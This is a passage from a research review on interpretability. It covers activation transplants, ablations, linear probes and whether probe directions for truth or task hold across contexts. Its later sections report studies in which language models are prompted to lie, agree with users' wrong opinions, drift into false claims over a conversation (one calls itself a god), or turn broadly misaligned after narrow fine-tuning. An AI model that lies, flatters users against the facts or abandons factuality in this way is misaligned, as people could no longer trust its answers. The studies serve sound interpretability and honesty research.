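Failure to recover a task's accuracy from a copied hidden state is harder to interpret. In two tasks, models had to count the colours or fruits in a list of three words. The models improved with more examples, but hidden states copied from prompts with 32 examples recovered less than half of the accuracy that the examples gave. Li and colleagues suggest that counting may need information spread over several tokens or layers. Alternatively, overwriting a hidden state may destroy something the model needs. Their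 method copies the hidden state from one layer at one token, so it can't distinguish these explanations.

An ablation removes information from a hidden state, for example by replacing one coordinate with its average. If performance drops, the model probably depended on that information. But performance may also drop because the edit produced a hidden state unlike any the model normally encounters, so researchers compare the ablation with edits in random directions, as Yan and colleagues did in their toy models. If performance does not drop, the model may not have used the information, or it may hold another copy elsewhere.

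What an intervention targets matters as much as whether it succeeds. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) tested two models on 25 reasoning tasks. They let a model write out its reasoning, saved the hidden state at each token, and copied each state into a prompt that asked only for the answer. A state counted as recovering if the model then answered correctly, and as failed otherwise. In LLaMA 3.1 8B, 17% of the states were recovering.

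A linear probe distinguished recovering from failed states on held-out questions with an average AUROC of 0.84. The probe predicts the result of an intervention, so its score gives some evidence about what the model uses as well as what its states contain. For each question, the researchers also averaged the recovering states and subtracted half the average of the failed ones. They turned the last hidden state of the answer-only prompt towards that direction, keeping the state's length the same. The table shows the average accuracy of LLaMA 3.1 8B.

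| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Answer only | 46% |
| Written-out reasoning | 69% |
| Answer only, turned towards the question's own direction | 85% |
| Answer only, turned towards the task's average direction | 46% |

The edit works only with a direction made for the individual question. A direction averaged over a task's questions has no overall benefit, so the large effect is not evidence of a shared task vector. The researchers also need the correct answers to decide which states are recovering, so the model could not reach 85% without them. The direction may also partly encode the answer itself instead of a way to find it.

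A high decoding error doesn't rule out usable information either. On causal judgement questions, the probe for the other model, Qwen 2.5 7B, had an AUROC of 0.52, barely better than chance. Yet directions built from the same states raised accuracy on these questions from 56% with the answer-only prompt to 86%. A single probe for all questions can miss something that varies between them.

### Do larger changes in hidden states have larger effects?

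A new context can move the hidden state a long way while the task stays the same, but this doesn't necessarily mean that the context had a large influence on how the model performs the task. *Do Code Language Models Use Tests?* (Liang, Gan and colleagues, 2026) compared the size of the shift with the model's performance. The study gave Qwen2.5-Coder-7B short programming problems, with a description, some test cases or both in the prompt. It measured the shift of the hidden state at the end of the prompt as 1 minus its cosine with the state for the description alone, averaged over layers. Separate tests, not shown to the model, determined whether the program was correct.

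| Prompt | Average shift | Correct programs |
|---|---|---|
| Description only | 0 | 63.8% |
| Description and one generated test | 0.0234 | 65.9% |
| Description and two generated tests | 0.0262 | 68.3% |
| Description and three generated tests | 0.0289 | 68.3% |
| Description and three original tests | 0.0301 | 71.2% |
| Tests only | 0.0428 | 54.8% |

The last row combines a shift measured with generated tests and an accuracy measured with the original tests. Among prompts with a description, larger shifts went with equal or better accuracy. The prompt without a description had the largest shift and the lowest accuracy, understandably, since it leaves out information the model needs. We therefore can't tell from the size of a shift alone whether it goes with better or worse accuracy.

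An exploratory analysis also compared individual problems, after accounting for how much text the tests added. The shift was 0.21 standard deviations larger where tests turned a failure into a success than where the problem failed either way, and 0.51 standard deviations larger where tests turned a success into a failure than where the problem succeeded either way. Larger shifts therefore went with changes in the result, especially harmful ones. Probes were better at identifying the type of prompt (AUC 0.95) than at predicting whether the program would be correct (AUC 0.72).

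Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, proved that hidden states and function can vary independently in two-layer linear networks. The first layer turns the input into a hidden state, and the second turns the hidden state into the output. Suppose the input is two unrelated numbers, a and b, each with an average of 0, and the correct output is a. All three networks below always output a.

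| Network | Hidden state | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (a, 0) | first coordinate |
| 2 | (a, b) | first coordinate |
| 3 | (a + b, b) | first coordinate minus second |

A linear fit from the hidden state to b has an R² of 0 in network 1 and an R² of 1 in the other two, although b does not affect the output of any of them. A network with the same hidden states as network 2 would compute b if it output the second coordinate instead of the first, so the same hidden states can be used to compute different outputs.

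Network 3 also shows that ablations can mislead. Its second coordinate only cancels the b that the first layer mixed into the first coordinate, so setting the second coordinate to 0 changes the output from a to a + b. Someone who saw this change might wrongly conclude that the task depends on b. Braun and colleagues' general formula for perfect solutions includes a term for this kind of cancellation.

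The least constrained of these solutions allow almost any hidden states. In one simulation, the researchers gradually changed a network's weights while keeping its output the same, and a linear decoder fitted at the start soon stopped working. In a second simulation, they used linear regression to predict one network's hidden states from another's. R² depended mainly on which type of solution each network had, and only slightly on whether they computed the same function.

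Robustness to small random changes in the weights removes this freedom, but good performance on new data and robustness to input noise do not. Robustness to weight changes favours small hidden states and small output weights, so the best solution drops irrelevant inputs, as network 1 does. The training data then determine how similar the hidden states are to each other. This may explain why trained networks often have hidden states that reflect the task, since training methods that keep weights small have a similar effect.

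The theorems don't cover transformers, but the researchers found the same freedom in a nonlinear network that recognizes handwritten digits. They rearranged the hidden states of 1,024 images into a picture of two elephants without changing the predicted digit for any training image. This shows that such an arrangement is possible, but not that training would produce one. The recurrent networks in the grid-walker study are a less artificial example. They came about as close to the lowest possible loss as the transformers but had a much weaker reverse fit.

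### The case for linear fits as a screen

Linear fits are still useful, because most of these false conclusions have a specific remedy. Holding out whole tasks prevents a probe from relying on memorized ones, a control task measures how much it could memorize, and a probe on the prompt text shows how much the hidden states add. Interventions can then test whether the model uses the information the probe still finds. Rahimi Noshanagh and Dehghani Amirabad recommend a similar order, with causal tests only after a probe on the hidden states has outperformed one on the prompt text and worked on other sets of tasks.

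The order makes sense because probes take little compute. Recording the hidden states of all five models in that study's main MMLU experiment took 1.2 hours on one graphics card, and running the probes for every grouping took another 6.8 hours. Transplants take more compute, so Mehrafarin and Konstas restricted theirs to three late layers.

A screen is useful only if it rules something out. In Li and colleagues' experiments, neither decoding nor transplants worked before the first complete example, so a probe alone would have ruled out those positions. After that example, the decoders succeeded at every format token, and transplants were needed to single out the colon before the answer.

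## Does a fit made in one context hold in another?

A representation is context-independent in one sense if the same direction encodes the task in every context. To test this, researchers fit a linear map on prompts from one context, freeze its weights and constant, and measure its error on prompts from another. They also need to fit a new map in the second context. If the new map fails too, the information may not be linearly decodable there, so the frozen map's failure is not evidence that the direction changed.

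### Three outcomes of the test

Much of the evidence concerns whether a statement is true, not which task a prompt sets, but the test is the same. In this example, true statements have the label +1 and false ones −1. In the original context, the true statements have hidden states (2, 1) and (2, −1), and the false ones have (−2, 1) and (−2, −1). The least-squares map predicts the label as half the first coordinate, with no error. The table shows the error, measured as 1 − R², when this map is applied unchanged to four new contexts.

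| New context | True statements | False statements | Error, fresh fit | Error, frozen fit | Accuracy, frozen fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direction holds | (2, 4), (2, 6) | (−2, 4), (−2, 6) | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| Direction holds, offset moves | (−4, 1), (−4, −1) | (−8, 1), (−8, −1) | 0 | 9 | 50% |
| Direction rotates by 90° | (1, 2), (−1, 2) | (1, −2), (−1, −2) | 0 | 1.25 | 50% |
| Direction reverses | (−2, 1), (−2, −1) | (2, 1), (2, −1) | 0 | 4 | 0% |

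In the bottom row, a fresh fit is right about every statement and the frozen fit is wrong about every one. Multiplying the frozen fit's output by −1 would correct every error. An accuracy far below 50% is therefore evidence that the hidden states still encode the information, but with the opposite sign.

The two rows with 50% accuracy have different causes. When the offset moves, the frozen map still gives every true statement a higher score than every false one, but all the scores are negative, so it classifies everything as false. Adding 3 to the constant fixes this, whereas no constant helps after a 90° rotation. The offset row has the largest error in the table even though its direction is intact, so the frozen map's R² alone can't distinguish the outcomes. AUROC, which depends only on how the scores rank the statements, is 1 for the moved offset, 0.5 for the rotation and 0 for the reversal.

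Offsets do shift in practice. Chat formatting shifts all the probe scores in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026), so the paper reports differences between groups of statements instead of raw scores. Reversals occur in brains as well as in language models. In *Neural geometry in the human hippocampus enables generalization across spatial position*, a classifier learned to distinguish left from right using neural activity related to a person's own position on a screen. It scored 0.73 on the position of the prey the person chose and 0.32 on the position of the prey the person did not choose. Both scores were far from those obtained with shuffled labels, and the researchers interpret the 0.32 as an inverted direction.

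### Partial rotation

Most real cases lie between these extremes. Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *How are linear representations learned?*, derive an approximate error rate for a frozen classifier that scores hidden states along the difference between the two class means:

error rate ≈ Φ(−α × d ÷ 2σ)

Here α is the cosine between the class difference in the original context and the one in the new context. The distance between the new class means is d, the standard deviation of the scores within each class is σ, and Φ(x) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below x. The formula assumes the researcher first re-centres the new hidden states on the midpoint of their two class means, which removes any shift in the offset.

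If the class means are four standard deviations apart, the error rate is 2% at a cosine of 1, 16% at 0.5 (a 60° rotation), 50% at 0 and 98% at −1. So when the classes are well separated, most answers are still right after a 60° rotation.

The cosine is closely related to the interaction between task and context. Let s be the effect of truth averaged over two contexts, and g the interaction. The difference between true and false statements is then 2(s + g) in one context and 2(s − g) in the other. If s and g are at right angles, the cosine is

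α = (‖s‖² − ‖g‖²) ÷ (‖s‖² + ‖g‖²)

If the interaction g is as large as the average effect s, the two directions are perpendicular, and if g is larger, they start to point in opposite directions. If g instead lies along s and is shorter than s, the cosine between the two directions stays at 1 and only the strength of the effect differs between contexts.

Yang, Saxe and Latham also proved that, in very wide idealized networks, two common kinds of nonlinear step can't strengthen this alignment and usually weaken it. They then removed the nonlinear step from a perceptron block in Gemma 4 E2B, a small open model, and measured the alignment of 18 bilingual concepts, such as the change from an English word to its Spanish equivalent. Alignment improved for all 18, but the accuracy of frozen probes rose by only about one percentage point on average.

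### Cross-condition generalization and parallelism

Neuroscientists had already turned the frozen-fit test into two standard scores. Bernardi, Benna and colleagues (2020), in *The geometry of abstraction in hippocampus and prefrontal cortex*, recorded neurons in monkeys that had to hold or release a button after seeing one of four images. Every 50 to 70 trials, the experiment switched without warning between two sets of rules, which changed the rule for all four images. The paper calls the current set of rules the context. In this report's terms it corresponds to the task, because it is hidden and determines the correct response. With four images and two sets of rules, there were eight conditions.

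Cross-condition generalization performance (CCGP) is the accuracy of a linear classifier on conditions left out of its training data. For example, researchers can train a classifier to identify the rule set using only rewarded conditions, then test it on unrewarded ones. They average the accuracy over all ways of choosing the training conditions. Ordinary cross-validation holds out trials but trains on every condition.

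The parallelism score measures the angle directly. Researchers pair up conditions from the two rule sets, take the direction from one member of each pair to the other, and compute the cosines between these directions. The score is the highest value across the possible pairings. For the four contexts in the table above, the cosine with the original direction is 1, 1, 0 and −1. A high score usually goes with a high CCGP but doesn't guarantee it, because the score doesn't account for offsets or noise.

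In one part of the prefrontal cortex, just after the image appeared, an ordinary classifier identified the rule set with an accuracy of about 0.9, while CCGP was at chance. The result would be the same if each condition produced a random pattern of activity across many neurons, because a classifier trained on some conditions would do no better than chance on the others. CCGP was also more closely related to behaviour. In all three brain areas, it was lower before the monkeys' errors than before their correct responses, whereas ordinary decoding accuracy did not differ significantly.

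Zeng and Wang (2026), in *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models*, gave Llama and Qwen models a text version of this task, with made-up words such as "baf" in place of images. After the rules switched, a model that had inferred a general change could respond correctly to a word it had not yet seen under the new rules. The researchers compared sessions in which models did this with sessions in which they didn't.

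| Frozen classifier | CCGP, no inference | CCGP, inference | Parallelism, no inference | Parallelism, inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word, tested across rule sets | 0.992 | 0.994 | 0.954 | 0.966 |
| Rule set, tested across words | 0.754 | 0.850 | 0.407 | 0.495 |

The code for the word generalized across rule sets in both kinds of session, and the code for the rule set transferred better in sessions where the model made the inference. A parallelism of 0.495 corresponds to an angle of about 60°, so cross-condition generalization performance (CCGP) can reach 0.85 even when the directions are not close to parallel.

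In a further experiment, training the models to make these directions more parallel increased the share of sessions with inference from 16% to 43%. The training used labels for the rule set, response and outcome, so part of the gain may come from what the models learned about the task from the labels and not from the geometry alone.

### Transfer between datasets

Some directions fitted to a language model's hidden states in one context also work well in another. *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) tested a probe for the direction of cause and effect on two benchmarks, one with everyday words and one with nonsense words. At layer 24, probes trained on either benchmark and tested on the other without retraining scored at least 0.969, about as high as probes tested on their own benchmark. In earlier layers, the direction the probe found also depended on the particular words.

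Other directions still work in new contexts, but less accurately. In *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026), probes for grammatical sentences worked on kinds of error that were not in their training data. Probes tested on the kind of error they were trained on were on average 14% more accurate at the critical part of the sentence and 7% more accurate at its end.

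More context can also make directions align more closely. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) compared the differences between concept vectors after 120 demonstrations with the same differences after fewer demonstrations. The parallelism score rose from 0.840 with one demonstration to 0.974 with 24.

Successful transfer is still limited evidence about the hidden state as a whole. *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt, 2026) compared trained networks with random ones in a simulation. At large widths, frozen fits to the random networks did nearly as well outside the training distribution as fits to the trained ones. But the reverse fit had an R² of only about 0.2 in wide random networks, compared with 0.99 in a trained one. Kutluozen and colleagues conclude that poor transfer rules out a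 hidden state that is mostly a linear code for the target, but good transfer does not establish one.

### Factuality during a conversation

A conversation changes the context gradually, so researchers can apply a frozen fit after every turn. Lampinen, Li and colleagues did this, mainly with Gemma 3 27B, in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026). They wrote yes/no questions, appended both possible answers to each, and recorded the hidden state at "Yes" or "No". They then trained a logistic regression on these states to predict whether the answer was factual.

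For each question, they subtracted the non-factual answer's score from the factual answer's, then added up these margins. A shift in offset cancels out of each margin. If the factual answer scores −1 and the other −3, the classifier rejects both, but the margin is still +2. A negative total means the non-factual answers score higher overall.

The first test used a short prompt that announced "opposite day" and then gave two questions with wrong answers. The margin for unrelated science questions became negative, and a direction for ethical answers also reversed. The regression might have found a direction for the answer the model was expected to give, which matches the factual answer only in ordinary prompts. Lampinen and colleagues therefore added opposite-day prompts to the regression's training data for the later tests, so that the direction had to identify factual answers in both settings.

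This more robust direction still reversed in two longer conversations. In one, the model discussed its own consciousness. In the other, it described the spiritual power of chakras and eventually called itself a god. Both scripts came from other sources, and the researchers replayed them as if Gemma had written the model's side. The margins became negative for questions about each conversation's topic but stayed roughly the same for general questions. Gemma's own answers changed similarly.

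| Questions | Accuracy, empty context | After consciousness conversation | After chakras conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99% | 95% | 95% |
| Facts about the model | 90% | 87% | 63% |
| Consciousness | 86% | 36% | not tested |
| Chakras | 78% | not tested | 0% |

The reversal appeared in nearly all layers from which factuality could be decoded, starting about a third of the way through the model. It also appeared when Gemma wrote its own replies in the consciousness conversation. The 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma changed somewhat less, and the 4-billion-parameter version hardly at all. Qwen3 14B showed the reversal on opposite day, but it answered the consciousness questions at chance even without a conversation, so there was no baseline for the longer tests.

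Stories moved the margins much less than the conversation about consciousness did. A science-fiction story about a civilization inside the sun barely moved them, and a story in which a language model with Gemma's name becomes conscious moved them more. Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025) ran a related test in *Representational Stability of Truth in Large Language Models*. They refitted truth probes for 16 models after changing how they labelled statements that are neither true nor false. Relabelling claims from well-known fiction moved the probe's boundary less than relabelling claims about unfamiliar, invented things.

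Lampinen and colleagues ran their steering experiments with a different direction, fitted just before the answer. In an empty context, steering with it made the model say "yes" more often. The same edit made the model say "no" more often after the chakras conversation, but worked as intended after the consciousness conversation. These experiments don't test whether the factuality direction itself affects the answers, because that direction was fitted at a later position. The researchers also tested only a few conversations, since each one needs its own questions.

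### Rotation across layers

If a prompt reverses a direction, comparing layers can show where the reversal happens. In *Representations in Motion* (October 2026), Yang, Chan and colleagues compared prompts that ask for honest answers with 156 system prompts that tell the model to lie, mainly in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. In each layer, they took the difference between the average hidden states of true and false statements, once for honest prompts and once for lying prompts, and computed the cosine between the two differences.

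The rotation metric, r, is the largest drop in this cosine from any layer in the first half of the model to any layer in the second half. If the cosine is 0.9 in layer 8 and reaches its lowest value, −0.6, in layer 28, r is 1.5. The metric ranges from 0 (no rotation) to 2 (a change from identical to opposite directions).

Under lying prompts, the two directions were nearly parallel at first, began to separate around layer 9 and were almost opposite in late layers. The average r over all 156 prompts was 1.291. The table includes only trials in which the model behaved as intended, which left 148 lying prompts. The p-values come from shuffling the labels, such as true and false, 10,000 times.

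| Task | Prompts | Average r | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying | 148 | 1.447 | < 0.0001 |
| Describing a scene from another person's side | 20 | 1.402 | < 0.0001 |
| Agreeing with a user's wrong opinion | 97 | 1.162 | 0.632 |
| Hallucination (control) | 20 | 0.881 | 0.0003 |

The paper counts agreement with the user as a case of rotation, but shuffled labels gave an r at least as high 63% of the time. Because r is the largest drop among many pairs of layers, it can be well above 0 by chance. The control compares questions that the model reliably gets right with ones it reliably gets wrong. It should show no rotation, but its result was also significant, despite a lower average. Yang, Chan and colleagues note that the hidden states in the control form curves, which makes a cosine between two straight directions less meaningful. The evidence for rotation is good for lying and for the change of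 viewpoint, but weak for agreement.

The code for truth doesn't have to rotate for r to be large. Suppose one coordinate encodes whether the statement is true and another encodes the answer the model is about to give. If truth contributes 1 and the answer contributes q, the difference between true and false statements points along (1, q) for honest prompts and (1, −q) for lying ones. The cosine between these directions is (1 − q²) ÷ (1 + q²). As q grows from 0 in early layers to 3 in late ones, the cosine falls from 1 to −0.8 and r is 1.8, even though each coordinate still encodes the same thing.

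This explanation is plausible because late layers have to prepare the answer, and in successful lies the answer is always the opposite of the truth. Changing the viewpoint also swaps the answers, since an object on one person's left is on the right of someone sitting opposite. When the model failed to lie, r averaged only 1.030, though this group had just six prompts.

To look for a cause, Yang, Chan and colleagues copied average attention-head outputs from lying prompts into honest ones. Copying the outputs of a handful of heads, mostly in layers 13 to 15, produced most of the change in the answer and also rotated the direction. Copying from randomly chosen heads had almost no effect. They conclude that the rotation and the lying have a common cause, not that the rotation produces the lie.

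A classifier fitted on one kind of lying was less accurate when applied, without refitting, to another. It used three directions across all layers to distinguish honest answers, successful lies and failed lies, with chance accuracy of about 33%. When fitted on explicit instructions to lie, it was 90% accurate on those prompts and 68% accurate on role-play prompts that only gave the model a reason to lie, such as a sales target. Transfer the other way reduced accuracy from 82% to 76%.

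### Separating what holds from what changes

Suppose the direction separating true statements from false ones is (1, 3) in one context and (1, −3) in another. Their average, (1, 0), identifies true statements in both contexts, while the remainders, (0, 3) and (0, −3), are each specific to one context. A probe fitted only to the first context would rely mostly on the second coordinate, because it has the wider spread, and would fail in the other context.

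*Extracting Representations in LLMs Robust to Distribution Shifts* (2026) presents Context-Aided Representation Extraction (CARE), a method that splits a concept into one direction that stays the same across environments and a set of directions specific to each environment. The researchers tested it on subject-verb agreement and the detection of harmful prompts. They varied how strongly the concept correlated with a feature of the environment, as would happen if harmful prompts were mostly questions in one dataset and mostly commands in another. CARE remained robust under these shifts, both for measuring the concept and for changing it in the model. The fitted directions also indicate whether a concept needs one direction or several.

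Opiełka and colleagues similarly separate a task from its format, but they do so with concept vectors, which they build from selected attention heads. Neither approach shows that a direction is invariant beyond the contexts the researchers included. Lampinen and colleagues' factuality direction identified factual answers in both ordinary and opposite-day prompts, but it reversed in a conversation about chakras. Agreement and harmfulness may also be easier cases, because changing the dataset does not change which verb form is correct.

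### Has the encoding changed, or the role?

A reversal in conversation has at least two possible explanations. The model may have started to encode truth differently, so the old direction no longer means what it did. Or the direction may mean the same thing as before, but the model now places statements along it according to what someone in its current role would call true.

In the longer conversations, only answers related to the topic changed sides. General questions stayed stable, which counts against a complete change of encoding. If the direction had reversed for everything, the margin for science questions would also have become negative, as it did on opposite day.

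Lampinen and colleagues favour the role explanation. In a scripted argument between two copies of a model about whether they are conscious, the margin swung depending on which side's turn it was. A lasting change in what the model encodes as true would not produce such swings. The similar results for replayed and self-written conversations, and the weak effect of stories, also fit the idea that the model takes on a role set by the conversation.

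Sturgeon and colleagues found that roles affect truth probes much less. They had Llama 3.3 70B play 15 historical characters and tested false statements that the character would have believed, such as the claim, accepted by Darwin's contemporaries, that an aether carries light. With only a system prompt, the model gave the character's identity every time, but the frozen probe showed little sign that the model now encoded these statements as true. The role still had some influence, since for all 15 characters, false statements the character would have believed lost less of their score than ones the character would have rejected.

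The contrast with the chakras conversation may come from the topics, the models or the many turns in which the model had already taken a position. The placement of the statements is a less likely reason, because Sturgeon and colleagues got similar results when they put the statements in the model's turn instead of the user's.

Changing a model's weights can change the encoding. Sturgeon and colleagues also studied emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of harmful examples makes a model misbehave broadly. After this training, the truth direction had a cosine similarity of only about 0.58 with the original, so they fitted a new probe to the retrained model. On a scale where false statements average 0 and true ones 1, false statements that deny or endorse historical atrocities rose by 0.28. Falsehoods believed by a historical character rose by only 0.05 after training on that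 character's answers. The truth direction had rotated, and particular statements had also moved along the new direction. A frozen probe alone could not have distinguished these two changes.

For conversations, the corresponding check would be to fit a new probe on general questions after the last turn. If both this probe and the frozen one showed that the topic's answers had changed sides, a rotated direction could not be the reason. A correction also tests the role explanation. After the chakras conversation, Lampinen and colleagues added an exchange in which the model criticized its earlier replies. The margin for chakra questions moved back substantially but did not become reliably positive, and the margin for general questions fell. If the model had simply switched to the role of a critic, both margins should have been clearly positive.
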